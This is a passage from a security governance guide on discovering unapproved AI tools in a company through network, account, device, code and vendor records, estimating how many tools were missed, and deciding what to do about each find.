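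Product documentation describes what a tool inspects, but not how often it succeeds. A company can get a rough idea at almost no cost by using a few AI tools on a company laptop and checking whether they appear in the report. An administrator who tried this posted the question *Defender for Cloud Apps Generative AI Category* on Microsoft's support forum. The software had found over 100 applications but no generative AI, even after the administrator used ChatGPT and Gemini on their own device. This is one anecdote, and the company also ran another vendor's antivirus software, which may have interfered.

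### What network records miss

Microsoft's broker can't discover an AI tool that isn't in its catalogue until Microsoft adds it or the customer defines it by hand. Vendors also change their web addresses, or use different ones for their websites and phone apps, and Microsoft warns that missing addresses make its blocking inconsistent. A search team can partly make up for this by listing the domains that match nothing in the catalogue, sorting them by upload volume and number of users, and looking up the top fifty.

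Personal and company accounts on the same service are hard to tell apart in network traffic because they use the same domain. An employee's personal ChatGPT account and the company's workspace both appear as chatgpt.com. Microsoft lets administrators tag an application as sanctioned or unsanctioned, but a single tag for all of ChatGPT can't separate an allowed company account from a forbidden personal one.

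A company that decrypts traffic can restrict an AI service to the company's own account. Its proxy adds a header, a short labelled field, with the account's ID to each request, and the service refuses any other account. Cato Networks' *Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)* gives the headers for ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic lists decryption as a requirement, since a proxy can't add a header to an encrypted request. It also tells administrators to overwrite any such header already in the request, so that users can't supply their own.

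AI features inside approved software leave almost no separate trace, because the user's text goes to the vendor's usual domain before the vendor's servers forward it to a language model. A subdomain such as ai.editor.example might reveal such a feature in a detailed log. But Microsoft set a deadline of 31 December 2025 for withdrawing the dashboard's breakdown by subdomain (*View discovered apps with the Cloud discovery dashboard*), so an analyst would have to look in the raw log.

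All of these logs also depend on traffic passing through company equipment. They don't record a laptop's connections over home wifi unless software on the laptop routes its traffic through the company's proxy or reports its connections. They also don't record anything from an employee's own phone on mobile data. The account restriction has the same limit. Anthropic notes that requests from a device off the network carry no header, so the service doesn't restrict them.

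### Sign-ins, emails and expenses

Single sign-on lets staff use one company login for many applications. Its log shows who signed in to which application and when, wherever they were working. It also helps distinguish use of a company account from use of another account on the same domain. If the proxy log shows an employee on chatgpt.com every day, but the sign-on log shows no login to the company's workspace for months, the employee is probably using another account. The sign-on log covers only applications connected to the company's login system, so it does not show accounts opened with a private email address and a password.

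AI services usually email new users to confirm their address. An administrator can search the mail system's delivery log for the services' known addresses and for subjects such as "Verify your email" without opening anyone's messages. A match shows when someone opened an account, though they may have tried the tool only briefly.

An employer may later be able to take over a Claude account that an employee created with a work email address. Anthropic's consumer terms, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*, allow Anthropic to link such an account to the employer's enterprise account, whose administrator may then be able to see its contents. This does not cover accounts created with private addresses, and PromptArmor, a security company, found no restriction that stops staff from creating them.

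Expense claims and company card statements show paid subscriptions, usually with a name and department. They don't show free accounts or subscriptions that staff pay for themselves. If someone subscribes through a phone's app store, the statement may list only Apple or Google. A claim that recurs every month is better evidence of use than a sign-up email, although people sometimes forget to cancel subscriptions they no longer use.

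### How an account grant works

Account grants need particular attention because they can give an AI tool continuing access to company data. The data goes directly from the email or document provider to the tool's servers, so the company's network logs don't record the transfer.

Suppose an employee wants NoteWren, a fictional AI tool that summarises meetings, to read her work calendar and documents. She clicks "Continue with Google" on its website. The site sends her browser to Google with NoteWren's ID and a list of scopes, the permissions the tool requests. Google asks for her password and a second factor, such as a code from her phone, and does not share either with NoteWren.

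Google then shows a consent screen that names the tool and describes the scopes in everyday language. A narrow scope might cover only calendar events, while a broad one might let the tool read, send and delete all her email. The tool's maker chooses which scopes to request and may ask for far more access than the tool needs. An employer can require an administrator to approve unfamiliar applications, but if it hasn't, she can click "Allow" and finish in seconds.

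Her browser returns to NoteWren with a short-lived code, which NoteWren's server exchanges for tokens. A token is a long string of characters that works like a key card. An access token gives the server access to the data within the agreed scopes, typically for about an hour. Until it expires or someone revokes it, a refresh token lets the server get new access tokens without involving her again. NoteWren can therefore fetch her documents even when her laptop is switched off.

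When NoteWren requests a document, Google checks the token, not the password. Changing the password may therefore leave the tool's access intact, though providers make exceptions. Google, for instance, cancels refresh tokens that cover Gmail when the user changes her password, but not tokens that cover only her calendar. Revoking the grant is a more reliable way to end access. A thief with a stolen token also avoids the second-factor check, because the user already passed it when she gave her consent.

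Administrators of Google and Microsoft work accounts can list the applications that staff have granted access to, along with each application's users and scopes (the permissions it was given). This is the most informative account record for an inventory because the scopes show which data a tool can reach, though not what it has read. An application's name doesn't always show whether it uses AI, so somebody has to look up the unfamiliar ones. The list doesn't include access granted from private accounts.

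### Stolen tokens at Drift and Context.ai

In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens to copy data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their client records, and Salesloft held the tokens for these connections. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, Salesloft said that the attackers had reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and obtained the tokens there. Salesloft did not explain how they got in or why it kept tokens there.

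*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers ran queries to count a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. They then searched this data for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud. They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

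Drift's tokens were valid, so the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform or any customer's password. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to access email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

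Most of Drift's customers had presumably bought and connected it on purpose, so a search for unapproved tools would have missed it. An inventory that included approved tools would still have helped, because the security team could have checked at once whether the company used Drift and which systems were connected to it.

The 2026 break-in at Vercel began with a tool the company had not bought. Context.ai's statement, *Security Update* (2026), says that at least one Vercel employee had signed up for its consumer product with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* attributes the problem to how companies define a vendor, because a company that checks its vendors will not check a firm it doesn't count as one.

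The warning also came late. Trend Micro dates the start of the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai found and stopped the attacker in March, but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably stolen users' tokens. Vercel (2026) then published the ID of Context.ai's application so that administrators elsewhere could check their grants for it. A proxy log might have shown that someone had visited Context.ai's website, but not that the tool still had access to the employee's account.

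### From log lines to an inventory

Imagine that the insurer pays for a ChatGPT workspace, which staff reach through single sign-on, and has also approved a document editor. Its combined proxy and firewall log includes these invented lines:

```
date    time   user         destination           sent    received
9 Nov   09:14  a.lindqvist  chatgpt.com           24 KB   2.1 MB
9 Nov   10:42  m.okafor     claude.ai             6.3 MB  0.9 MB
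10 Nov  02:00  svc-files    203.0.113.25          310 MB  0.2 MB
10 Nov  11:20  t.brandt     docs.editor.example   41 KB   0.6 MB
10 Nov  14:05  r.singh      app.notewren.example  48 MB   1.4 MB
```

The broker labels chatgpt.com and claude.ai as generative AI and the editor as productivity software. It matches the numerical address to an AI image generator and finds no match for NoteWren.

The analyst starts with the largest upload, 310 megabytes that apparently went to the image generator. The user, svc-files, is an account that belongs to a program, and the upload happened at two in the morning, an unusual time to generate images. The DNS log shows that the same server looked up backup.vault.example at 02.00. This domain belongs to the insurer's approved backup provider, which uses the same hosting company as the image generator and shares an address with it, so the match with the image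 generator is false.

The analyst could exclude svc-files from future reports. In Microsoft's broker, an exclusion applies only to new data, and old entries remain for the 90-day retention period. Excluding the account would also hide any real AI use by other programs running under it, so correcting the match would be safer.

Lindqvist's 24 kilobytes look like a visit or a short prompt, and the sign-on log shows that she entered the company's workspace a minute earlier. She could also have a second, private account, but these records give no reason to suspect one. Brandt's line would look much the same whether or not he had pressed the editor's AI button, so the analyst needs to check the editor's settings instead.

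The insurer has no Claude plan. Okafor's 6.3 megabytes of traffic probably included a file, and she has expensed $20 a month for Claude since August. When the analyst asks, she says she uploads claim files to get summaries.

NoteWren turns up when the analyst sorts the unmatched domains by upload volume. Its website advertises AI summaries of recorded meetings. The list of account grants shows that Singh has let it read his calendar and documents, and so have two colleagues who work from home and never appear in the proxy log. The analyst adds two entries to the inventory:

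| Tool | Owner | Data it can reach | Evidence | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal plan | M. Okafor, claims | Claim files she uploads, some with medical details | Proxy log, expense claims, conversation with her | Not approved |
| NoteWren | R. Singh and two colleagues, sales | Meeting recordings, plus calendars and documents through account grants | Proxy log, grant list, vendor's website | Not approved |

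## Finding AI on devices, in code and inside approved software

Some AI use leaves little trace in network and account records. A browser extension can send an internal web page to a company that no catalogue lists, and a model on a laptop can run without a network connection. To find these uses, an organisation has to inspect its devices, its own code and cloud accounts, and the software it has already approved.

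### Browser extensions

Every Chrome extension contains a manifest, a file that declares what the extension may do. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) describes the two parts that carry out most of an extension's functions. A content script runs inside a web page and can read and change its text. A service worker runs in the background with broader permissions and can send that text to a server.

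A company that manages its staff's Chrome browsers can get a list of extensions from Google's admin console. Google's *View app and extension usage details* lists the report's fields, including each extension's ID, how many browsers have it, how it was installed and whether it is still in the Chrome Web Store. Clicking an entry shows the permissions it requests, the websites it can reach, and the machines and users that have it. An administrator must first turn on cloud reporting, and Google says the data can take up to 24 hours to appear. The report has no field for AI, so an analyst has to pick out likely extensions by name and description. It also omits browsers the company hasn't enrolled, such as a copy of Firefox that an employee installed.

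Two entries in an extension's manifest largely determine which pages it can read. `host_permissions` lists the sites the extension may access, and `content_scripts.matches` lists the pages where Chrome inserts its script. In either entry, the pattern `<all_urls>` covers every site, including internal ones behind a login. Google notes that a content script declared in the manifest needs no host permission, so a reviewer who checks only `host_permissions` can miss an extension that reads every page. The `debugger` permission is just as broad. According to Google, Chrome warns users that an extension requesting it can "read and change all your data on all websites". The narrower `activeTab` permission gives access to the current page only after the user invokes the extension.

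An extension's permissions show what it could read, but not what it sends. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular AI assistants for Chrome on 20 websites, half of them behind a login. They asked each assistant to summarise the page and answer a question about it, and decrypted the browser's traffic to see what was sent. Harpa collected the full page on all 20 sites. Merlin also collected what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax site. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server fetched the page, so it couldn't get anything behind a login.

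Nine of the ten assistants sent their requests to the extension maker's own servers, which called a language model, so a network log would show a visit to a little-known domain instead of ChatGPT or Gemini. The products may have changed since the tests, but a company can run the same tests on any extension it is considering.

Developers' own statements are less reliable evidence. Harpa's store page, for example, said that it did not collect user data. In a 2026 study of 442 AI extensions by Incogni, a privacy company, 52 per cent collected user data, IT-Online reports. Incogni's *Ranking AI-Powered Chrome Extensions by Privacy Risk in 2025* put the figure at 67 per cent a year earlier. The fall may not be real, because the newer sample is nearly twice as large and Incogni relied on what developers declared about data collection.

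A few AI extensions are malicious. Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 5,551 extensions with AI-related words in their name or description, all released between January and mid-September 2025. They filtered these by manifest, the reputation of the domains contacted and network behaviour, then reviewed the candidates by hand. They found 154 previously unreported malicious extensions, 2.8 per cent of the total. The true share could be higher, since the filters may have missed some.

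Some malicious extensions start out harmless and change in a later update. Chrome warns users when an update requires access to more sites, but an extension that can already read every page can change without triggering that warning. An inventory should therefore record each extension's name and the version someone reviewed.

### Desktop assistants and coding agents

A desktop assistant such as Claude Desktop usually appears in the list of installed programs that device management software collects. Command-line coding agents are easier to miss, because developers often install them through a package manager, which may add nothing to that list. The agent still appears among the running processes while someone uses it, but sometimes only as `node`, a program that runs all kinds of JavaScript. The analyst then needs the full command that started the process to identify the agent.

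Agents also leave settings folders behind. Claude Code, for example, keeps one called `.claude` in the user's home folder, and OpenAI's Codex keeps one called `.codex`. Such a folder shows that someone has run the agent, perhaps only once. The settings inside can be more useful because they may show which commands the agent can run without asking the user.

Microsoft has built this kind of search into Defender for Endpoint, its security software for company devices. Microsoft lists about two dozen products that Defender can find on Windows, including coding agents, desktop assistants and extensions for code editors. The inventory has one entry for each combination of user, device and type of agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders for one user on one device counts once. According to Microsoft, each entry shows the agent's version and process, when Defender first detected it, any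 MCP servers it uses and its "auto-approve" status.

In June, Miller (2026) reported in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that the feature was still in preview, needed the more expensive Plan 2 licence and should be fully released in the second half of the year. A company whose developers use Macs would need a different tool.

No list of products will include an agent that an employee wrote last week. A security team has to look for behaviour instead, such as a Python process alternating between contacting a model provider and running commands. Ordinary automation can look similar, so someone still has to ask the owner what the script does.

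### MCP servers

Many agents now reach the company's data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives a model tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending a message.

Suppose a developer at the insurer connects a desktop assistant to the claims database and asks how many claims from Leeds are open. The assistant has already retrieved a list of tools and their descriptions from the MCP server. The model selects a tool called `query_claims`, the assistant passes the request to the server, and the server runs the query. The assistant then adds the results to the model's input. If the model runs in a provider's data centre, the claims data go there too.

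MCP servers can run on the user's own machine or elsewhere. The assistant starts a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it directly, so this conversation never crosses the network. A search for local servers therefore starts with the assistant's configuration files. Token Security, which sells a discovery product, collects files such as `claude_desktop_config.json` and `.mcp.json` from devices. Tenable's *MCP JSON Config Detected (Windows)* (2025) describes a similar check in a widely used vulnerability scanner. An invented file might read:

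```
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "claims-db": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["claims-mcp"],
      "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "..." }
    },
    "notes": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://mcp.notes.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The first entry makes the assistant start a local server from a package called claims-mcp and give it the database password. The second connects to a remote server run by another company. The analyst can investigate both servers for the inventory, and has also found a password stored in plain text. Such passwords often end up in public. GitGuardian's *AI agents and MCP inventory* reports 24,008 unique secrets in public MCP configuration files in 2025. Collection tools should mask these values, as Tenable's does, so that the inventory doesn't store passwords too.

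A proxy that decrypts traffic can recognise messages to remote MCP servers by fixed strings such as `initialize`, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such strings to search FOFA and Shodan, two databases of internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the protocol's opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

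Of the 7,973 servers, 40.55 per cent let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers the team examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one belonged to a customer management system meant for internal use, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven sources in July 2026, confirmed 640 servers and tested 414. He found that 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, the login standard behind account grants. Servers without OAuth aren't necessarily open, because they can use a fixed key instead, as 29 per cent of servers in the larger study did. Of 464 servers he confirmed in one scan, 41.6 per cent were gone three days later. This turnover matters more for discovery than the lack of OAuth, because a company that scans its own addresses once a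 month would miss many short-lived servers.

Public directories of MCP servers offer little assurance. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX examined 15,465 indexed servers and found that the marketplaces did not vet them. Some entries pointed to expired domains, and anyone who registered one could receive the requests that agents still send to it.

### Models on laptops and servers

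A model that runs locally takes up a lot of disk space and memory, which makes it easier to find even when it produces no network traffic. Splunk's *LLM Model File Creation* describes a rule that raises an alert when a file in a common model format, such as `.gguf` or safetensors, appears on a Windows machine. Soto's *From Discovery to Defense* adds other signs to look for, namely the names of programs that run models, the folders they create and the ports (numbered channels for accepting connections) they use. Ollama normally uses port 11434 and LM Studio uses 1234, but users can change these, and other software can use the same numbers.

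Broad searches produce false alarms. One of Soto's sample queries looks for Jan, a program for running models, by matching any file whose path contains the letters "jan". If the system logged their creation, the query would label a spreadsheet called January-claims.xlsx and files in the home folder of an employee called Janet as Jan AI. Searching for the exact program name avoids most of these false alarms but misses renamed copies.

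Graphics processor (GPU) activity is another clue, because many local models run on GPUs. A model with seven billion weights, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes of GPU memory before it handles any text. Memory use jumps when the program loads the model, and GPU activity rises each time the model writes a reply. Video editing and engineering software also use GPUs heavily, so the analyst should check which process is using the memory. Heavy GPU use is more surprising on an accountant's laptop than on a designer's. Small models can run on an ordinary processor, so an idle GPU does not rule out a local model.

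Some AI programs leave more evidence of how they were used than others. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux machines, entered ten prompts in each, then searched the disks. LM Studio had stored every prompt and reply. Ollama had kept the prompts typed at its command line, but no replies. In interactive mode, llama.cpp left no prompts on the disk.

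An employer can identify which models staff use from the model files alone. Opening these histories is unnecessary for that purpose and would require the stronger legal justification that applies to reading content. Ollama keeps a manifest for each model with the cryptographic hashes (SHA-256) of its parts. LM Studio stores models in folders named after the publisher and repository, so the origin may remain visible even if someone renames the file.

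Local model servers sometimes become reachable from the internet. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to others, and it requires no password. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, researchers from two security companies scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,108 different Ollama hosts. They saw 36 per cent of these only once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts accounted for most of the activity. Over 48 per cent of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model operate other software. Many were on home networks, so the total is a poor measure of exposure in companies.

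Later counts vary with the method. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers in a scan on 10 November 2026. The earlier total of 175,108 included every host seen over most of a year, so the difference doesn't show a fall. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Censys, which took part in the earlier study, found that exposed AI tools of all kinds rose by more than 60 per cent in nine months. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 per cent of which required a login. A company can look up its own internet addresses in Shodan or Censys to check whether any of its AI tools are exposed.

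Rapid7 also read the list of models on each open server and found signs of outside access on 4,209 servers, or 54.8 per cent. On 1,817 servers, the list included models loaded from an IP address instead of a named repository. The owners of these servers may be running models that strangers put there.

The discovery team should therefore pass every local model it finds, along with any LoRA adapters, to whoever scans models, even if the employee had a good reason to use it. The fake Privacy Filter repository showed that a model's name is weak evidence of what it contains. The team should copy the files and record their hashes and source before asking the employee to delete anything. Otherwise, the scanners will have nothing to examine if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

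### Code, keys and cloud accounts

Software teams can build AI into a company's own products without installing an assistant or visiting a chatbot. The search usually begins with dependency lists, files such as `requirements.txt` in Python or `package.json` in JavaScript that name the outside libraries a program needs. Libraries such as `openai`, `anthropic` and `langchain` suggest that the program calls a hosted model, while `transformers` often means that it loads a model itself. Lock files are more complete because they also list each library's own dependencies.

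A library's name doesn't show which provider receives the data, because many services and local programs accept requests in OpenAI's format. A developer can use the `openai` library with a model on a laptop, for example. A listed library may also be left over from an abandoned experiment. And a program can call a model with an ordinary web request and no AI library, so the team should also search the code for providers' web addresses and for commands that load models, such as `from_pretrained`.

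Provider keys are another sign. A key is a long string that identifies the account to charge, and many start with a recognisable prefix, such as `sk-ant-` for Anthropic or `hf_` for Hugging Face. Scanners should search a repository's whole history, because deleting a key from the current version leaves it in earlier ones. If a key turns up, the company should cancel it and find out who owns the account. A key from an employee's private account may mean company data have been going to a provider under consumer terms.

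Cloud records show whether code actually runs. The monthly bill lists charges for services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, which offer models from several makers, often broken down by team or project. Amazon's standard audit log records who called which Bedrock model and when, but not the prompt, which only a separate logging feature captures. A model on a rented GPU machine appears on the bill as ordinary computing, so an analyst should ask about any expensive GPU machine without a known purpose. Agents that staff build on cloud platforms need a separate search. Microsoft offers an inventory, currently in preview, of agents built with Copilot Studio, Foundry, Bedrock and Vertex AI.

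The team can combine these findings in an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, datasets, libraries and outside services in one application. Two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for models and datasets. For an invented program that sorts the insurer's claims, the main entries might be:

| Component | Identifier | How the team found it |
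|---|---|---|
| Python library `transformers` | Version number | Lock file |
| Downloaded text classifier | Repository name and file hash | Code search, then the server's disk |
| Hosted language model on Bedrock | Model ID | Cloud audit log |
| 12,000 closed claims used for fine-tuning | Location of the dataset | Conversation with the developers |

A tool that reads only the code might produce the first row and perhaps half of the second. It would miss the hosted model if the program reads the model's name from a setting at startup, and it couldn't detect the claims. The bill also goes out of date when someone changes that setting, so the team should regenerate it with each release. The bill can later help someone check where a model came from, though a developer's entry doesn't prove it.

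### New AI features in approved software

AI in the insurer's approved document editor may leave nothing to find on the laptop or in the code. An update that adds an AI button can change where the insurer's data go without any new purchase. Before the update, the vendor might have stored the documents only on its own servers in Europe. Afterwards, when an employee presses the button, the vendor also sends the text to a model provider, perhaps in another country, which may keep it for a few weeks to check for abuse.

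An assistant that searches all of a user's files can also expose confidential information to a company's own staff. Many companies have folders that far too many people can open, which does little harm while nobody knows where to look. An employee who asks the assistant "What do our directors earn?" could now find a salary file in seconds, without any data going to a new company.

An analyst can look for new AI features in approved software in three places. Release notes describe new features and when they arrive, although vendors may call them "smart" or "intelligent" without mentioning AI. Administrator settings show whether a feature is on, for whom, and sometimes how many people have used it. These settings also matter most for control, because vendors often switch new features on by default. A vendor's list of subprocessors names the other companies that handle customers' data on its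 behalf, so a new model provider on that list is a strong sign of a new AI feature.

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a vendor that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before bringing in a subprocessor. If the contract gives general authorisation, the vendor must tell the customer about planned additions or replacements so that the customer can object. These notices often go to whoever signed the contract, so the customer should redirect them to the people who keep the inventory.

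In January 2026, for example, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor for its Copilot assistants and switched on Anthropic's models by default for most commercial customers, but left them off by default in the EU and the UK. Two customers with the same product could therefore have different data flows, and an administrator had to check the setting to know which applied.

However, subprocessor lists can miss new AI features because they list only companies. If the editor's vendor already uses Amazon to store documents, the list may not change when the vendor starts using a model on Amazon Bedrock. It also may not change if the vendor runs a model on its own servers. The insurer could ask for a contract term that requires notice of any new AI feature, and ask the vendor where the text goes, how long anyone keeps it and whether anyone trains a model on it.

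A company with 300 approved products can't read every release note, so it makes sense to start with products that hold sensitive data, such as email, documents, customer records and personnel files, and to check the rest when their contracts come up for renewal.

### Which records expose which uses

| Form of AI use | Network and account records | Device, code and vendor records | What can still escape |
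|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in a browser | Proxy and sign-on logs, expense claims | Browser history on managed devices | Use on a private phone |
| Browser extension | Visits to the extension maker's domain | Managed-browser report, manifest | Browsers the company hasn't enrolled |
| Tool connected to a work account | List of account grants | Usually none | Grants from private accounts |
| Desktop assistant or coding agent | Connections to a model provider | Installed programs, processes, settings folders | Scripts that staff wrote themselves |
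| MCP server | Decrypted traffic, for remote servers only | Configuration files, subprocesses | Short-lived servers |
| Local model | The original download | Model files, ports, processes, GPU use | Renamed files on external drives |
| AI in the company's own software | Connections from its servers, cloud bills | Dependency lists, code, keys, cloud audit logs | Models chosen by a setting at start-up |
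| AI feature in approved software | Almost nothing distinctive | Release notes, administrator settings, subprocessor lists | Unannounced features on the vendor's existing servers |

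## Judging what the search missed and acting on what it found

An inventory lists the AI tools that a search found, but doesn't show how many the search missed. An organisation can estimate that number by comparing two of the inventory's sources. It then has to decide what to do about each tool on the list.

### Estimating the number of unseen applications

Suppose the insurer finds 60 AI applications in its network traffic and 40 in its account records, with 24 in both. Then 36 appear only in traffic and 16 only in account records, so the insurer knows of 76 in total.

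The account records provide a test of the traffic logs. Of the 40 applications in the account records, the traffic logs also contain 24, or 60 per cent. If the logs catch 60 per cent of all the AI applications in use, the 60 they caught are 60 per cent of the total, so the total is 100:

estimated total = traffic × accounts / both = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

About 24 applications therefore remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 80 to 120.

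This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Health researchers use it to estimate how many deaths or illnesses no register has recorded. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compared official death records with church records and calculated the number missing from both directly, by multiplying the cases found only in one source by those found only in the other, then dividing by the cases found in both. For the insurer, 36 × 16 / 24 also gives 24.

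The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent, so an application's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of appearing in the other. This is unlikely to be true of AI tools. A chatbot with 400 users will probably show up in both traffic and account records, while a tool that one person tried twice may show up in neither. The overlap then consists mostly of popular tools, so both sources look more thorough than they are and the estimate is too low.

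The error can be large. Suppose the insurer's staff use 160 AI applications, 40 of them widely and 120 rarely. Traffic logs catch 75 per cent of the widely used applications and 25 per cent of the rarely used ones, for a total of 30 + 30 = 60. Account records catch 70 per cent and 10 per cent, for a total of 28 + 12 = 40. If the sources are independent within each group, 24 applications appear in both, 21 widely used and 3 rarely used. The analyst sees the same numbers as before and again estimates that 24 applications are unseen, but there are 84, and 81 of them are rarely used.

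An analyst can also make the lists dependent by accident, for example by searching the expense claims for names found in the proxy log. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* describes a similar problem in Norway, where a doctor may record a death as work-related because the authorities already know about it. The analyst should compile each list without consulting the other.

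Some errors make the estimate too high by reducing the overlap. Tools that only home workers use may appear in account records but never in office traffic. The analyst may also miss matches because one list has product names and the other has web addresses. Missing four matches would reduce the overlap to 20 and raise the estimate to 120. *Using the capture-recapture method to estimate the human immunodeficiency virus-positive population* warns that small overlaps are especially unreliable, because a few matches more or less can change the result a great deal.

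Mild cases of whooping cough in Ontario were less likely to reach any register, so *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a method that gives a lower bound. The insurer can likewise treat 100 as a minimum if names match properly between its two sources and few staff work from home. The estimate also leaves out tools that neither source could record, such as a chatbot on a private phone.

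### Surveys and amnesties

Two sources can't show whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three, and the insurer can get a third by surveying its staff. Suppose they name 30 AI applications, and only 15 are among the 76 already known. If the estimate of 100 were right, about 23 of the 30 should already have been known. Treating the 76 as one source and the survey as the other gives a new estimate of 76 × 30 / 15 = 152. This may still be too low, because people tend to remember the tools they use most.

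Survey questions work better if they are about tasks, such as "What do you use to summarise a long document?", because employees may not think of a browser extension or a new button in their editing software as AI. The survey should also cover personal phones. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study in which 61 per cent of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI. They admitted this to outside researchers, so an anonymous survey run by another company might get franker answers than one from the IT department.

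In an amnesty, the employer gives staff a few weeks to report their AI tools and promises not to punish past use. Unlike an anonymous survey, this identifies each tool's owner. A manager at the hosting company Fasthosts recommends an amnesty for shadow IT in bv.world's *Shadow IT* (2023), but this is a vendor's opinion, with no results to support it. An amnesty could plausibly encourage reporting, though. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* notes that people may hide AI use because they regard it as cheating or fear looking lazy. The NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance (July 2023) warns that if an employer punishes one person, colleagues will be reluctant to report their own tools.

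The promise can protect employees from discipline, but it can't remove the employer's legal duties. If a claims handler reports that she uploaded customers' files to a chatbot, the insurer may have had a data breach. Under the GDPR, it must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The employer should explain this in the announcement, or the first employee to come forward will feel tricked.

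### What to do with each find

The analyst should first confirm that the tool exists, that it uses AI and that somebody uses it. The insurer's supposed image generator, for example, was a backup service. Canale and Soulis found that the background services of Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex run whether or not anyone uses the applications.

Next, the analyst finds the tool's owner, the person who can explain what it is for and take responsibility for it. If several people use the tool, one of them or their manager should take this role. The manager may already know about it. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports a survey in which 57 per cent of employees who used shadow AI said their direct managers knew about it and supported it. A manager's support makes it harder to treat the employee as a rule-breaker, even though it isn't the organisation's approval.

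The analyst then needs to know what data the tool has already received, what it can still read, and what it can change. The owner can say what staff have uploaded, and the tool's permissions show what it can read and change. The account's terms also matter, because a free personal plan and a company contract for the same chatbot may have different rules on storing data and training on it.

The organisation can then choose one of four outcomes:

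- **Approve** the tool, and record its owner, version and permitted use in the inventory.
- **Replace** it with an approved tool that does the same job, and move any data worth keeping.
- **Restrict** it. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of ChatGPT at work, lists typical conditions: only certain departments may use it, users must have training first, they may enter documents only up to a set level of confidentiality, or they must remove personal details.
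- **Block** it, which includes revoking its account grants and cancelling its keys. Blocking only the website would leave these working.

A downloaded model also needs a scan of its files before anyone approves it.

### Three finds in order of urgency

Suppose the insurer finds three unapproved tools at once: a grammar extension on 30 browsers, a claims handler's personal chatbot account containing client files, and an agent that can write to the customer database. Ranking them by how much harm each could still do and how hard that harm would be to undo is better than ranking them by number of users, which would put the extension first.

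| Order | Find | Main danger | First action | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent that can write to the customer database | It can alter or delete records at any time | Suspend its database login within the hour | Restrict |
| 2 | Personal chatbot account given client files | Client data are already outside the company | Stop further uploads and assess the breach that day | Replace |
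| 3 | Grammar extension | It may send internal pages to its maker | Check its permissions that week | Approve or restrict |

The agent comes first because a mistake could spread through thousands of records before anyone noticed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC warned in September 2026 that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent can also gain the agent's data access and privileges. Suspending the agent's login is safer than closing the program, which might restart on a schedule. The analyst should save the agent's logs and compare recent database changes with a backup. If the agent does useful work, it could return with read-only access, or with a person approving each change.

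Much of the harm from uploading the client files may already have happened, but the case is urgent because of the reporting deadline. The Dutch data protection authority considers it a data breach when employees enter personal data into a chatbot against their employer's rules, according to Security Management's *AI waarschuwt voor datalekken bij gebruik AI chatbot*. The analyst should list the uploaded files before the employee deletes the conversations, because without a record the insurer can't tell clients what leaked. The employee also needs another way to do the work, or she may soon look for another chatbot.

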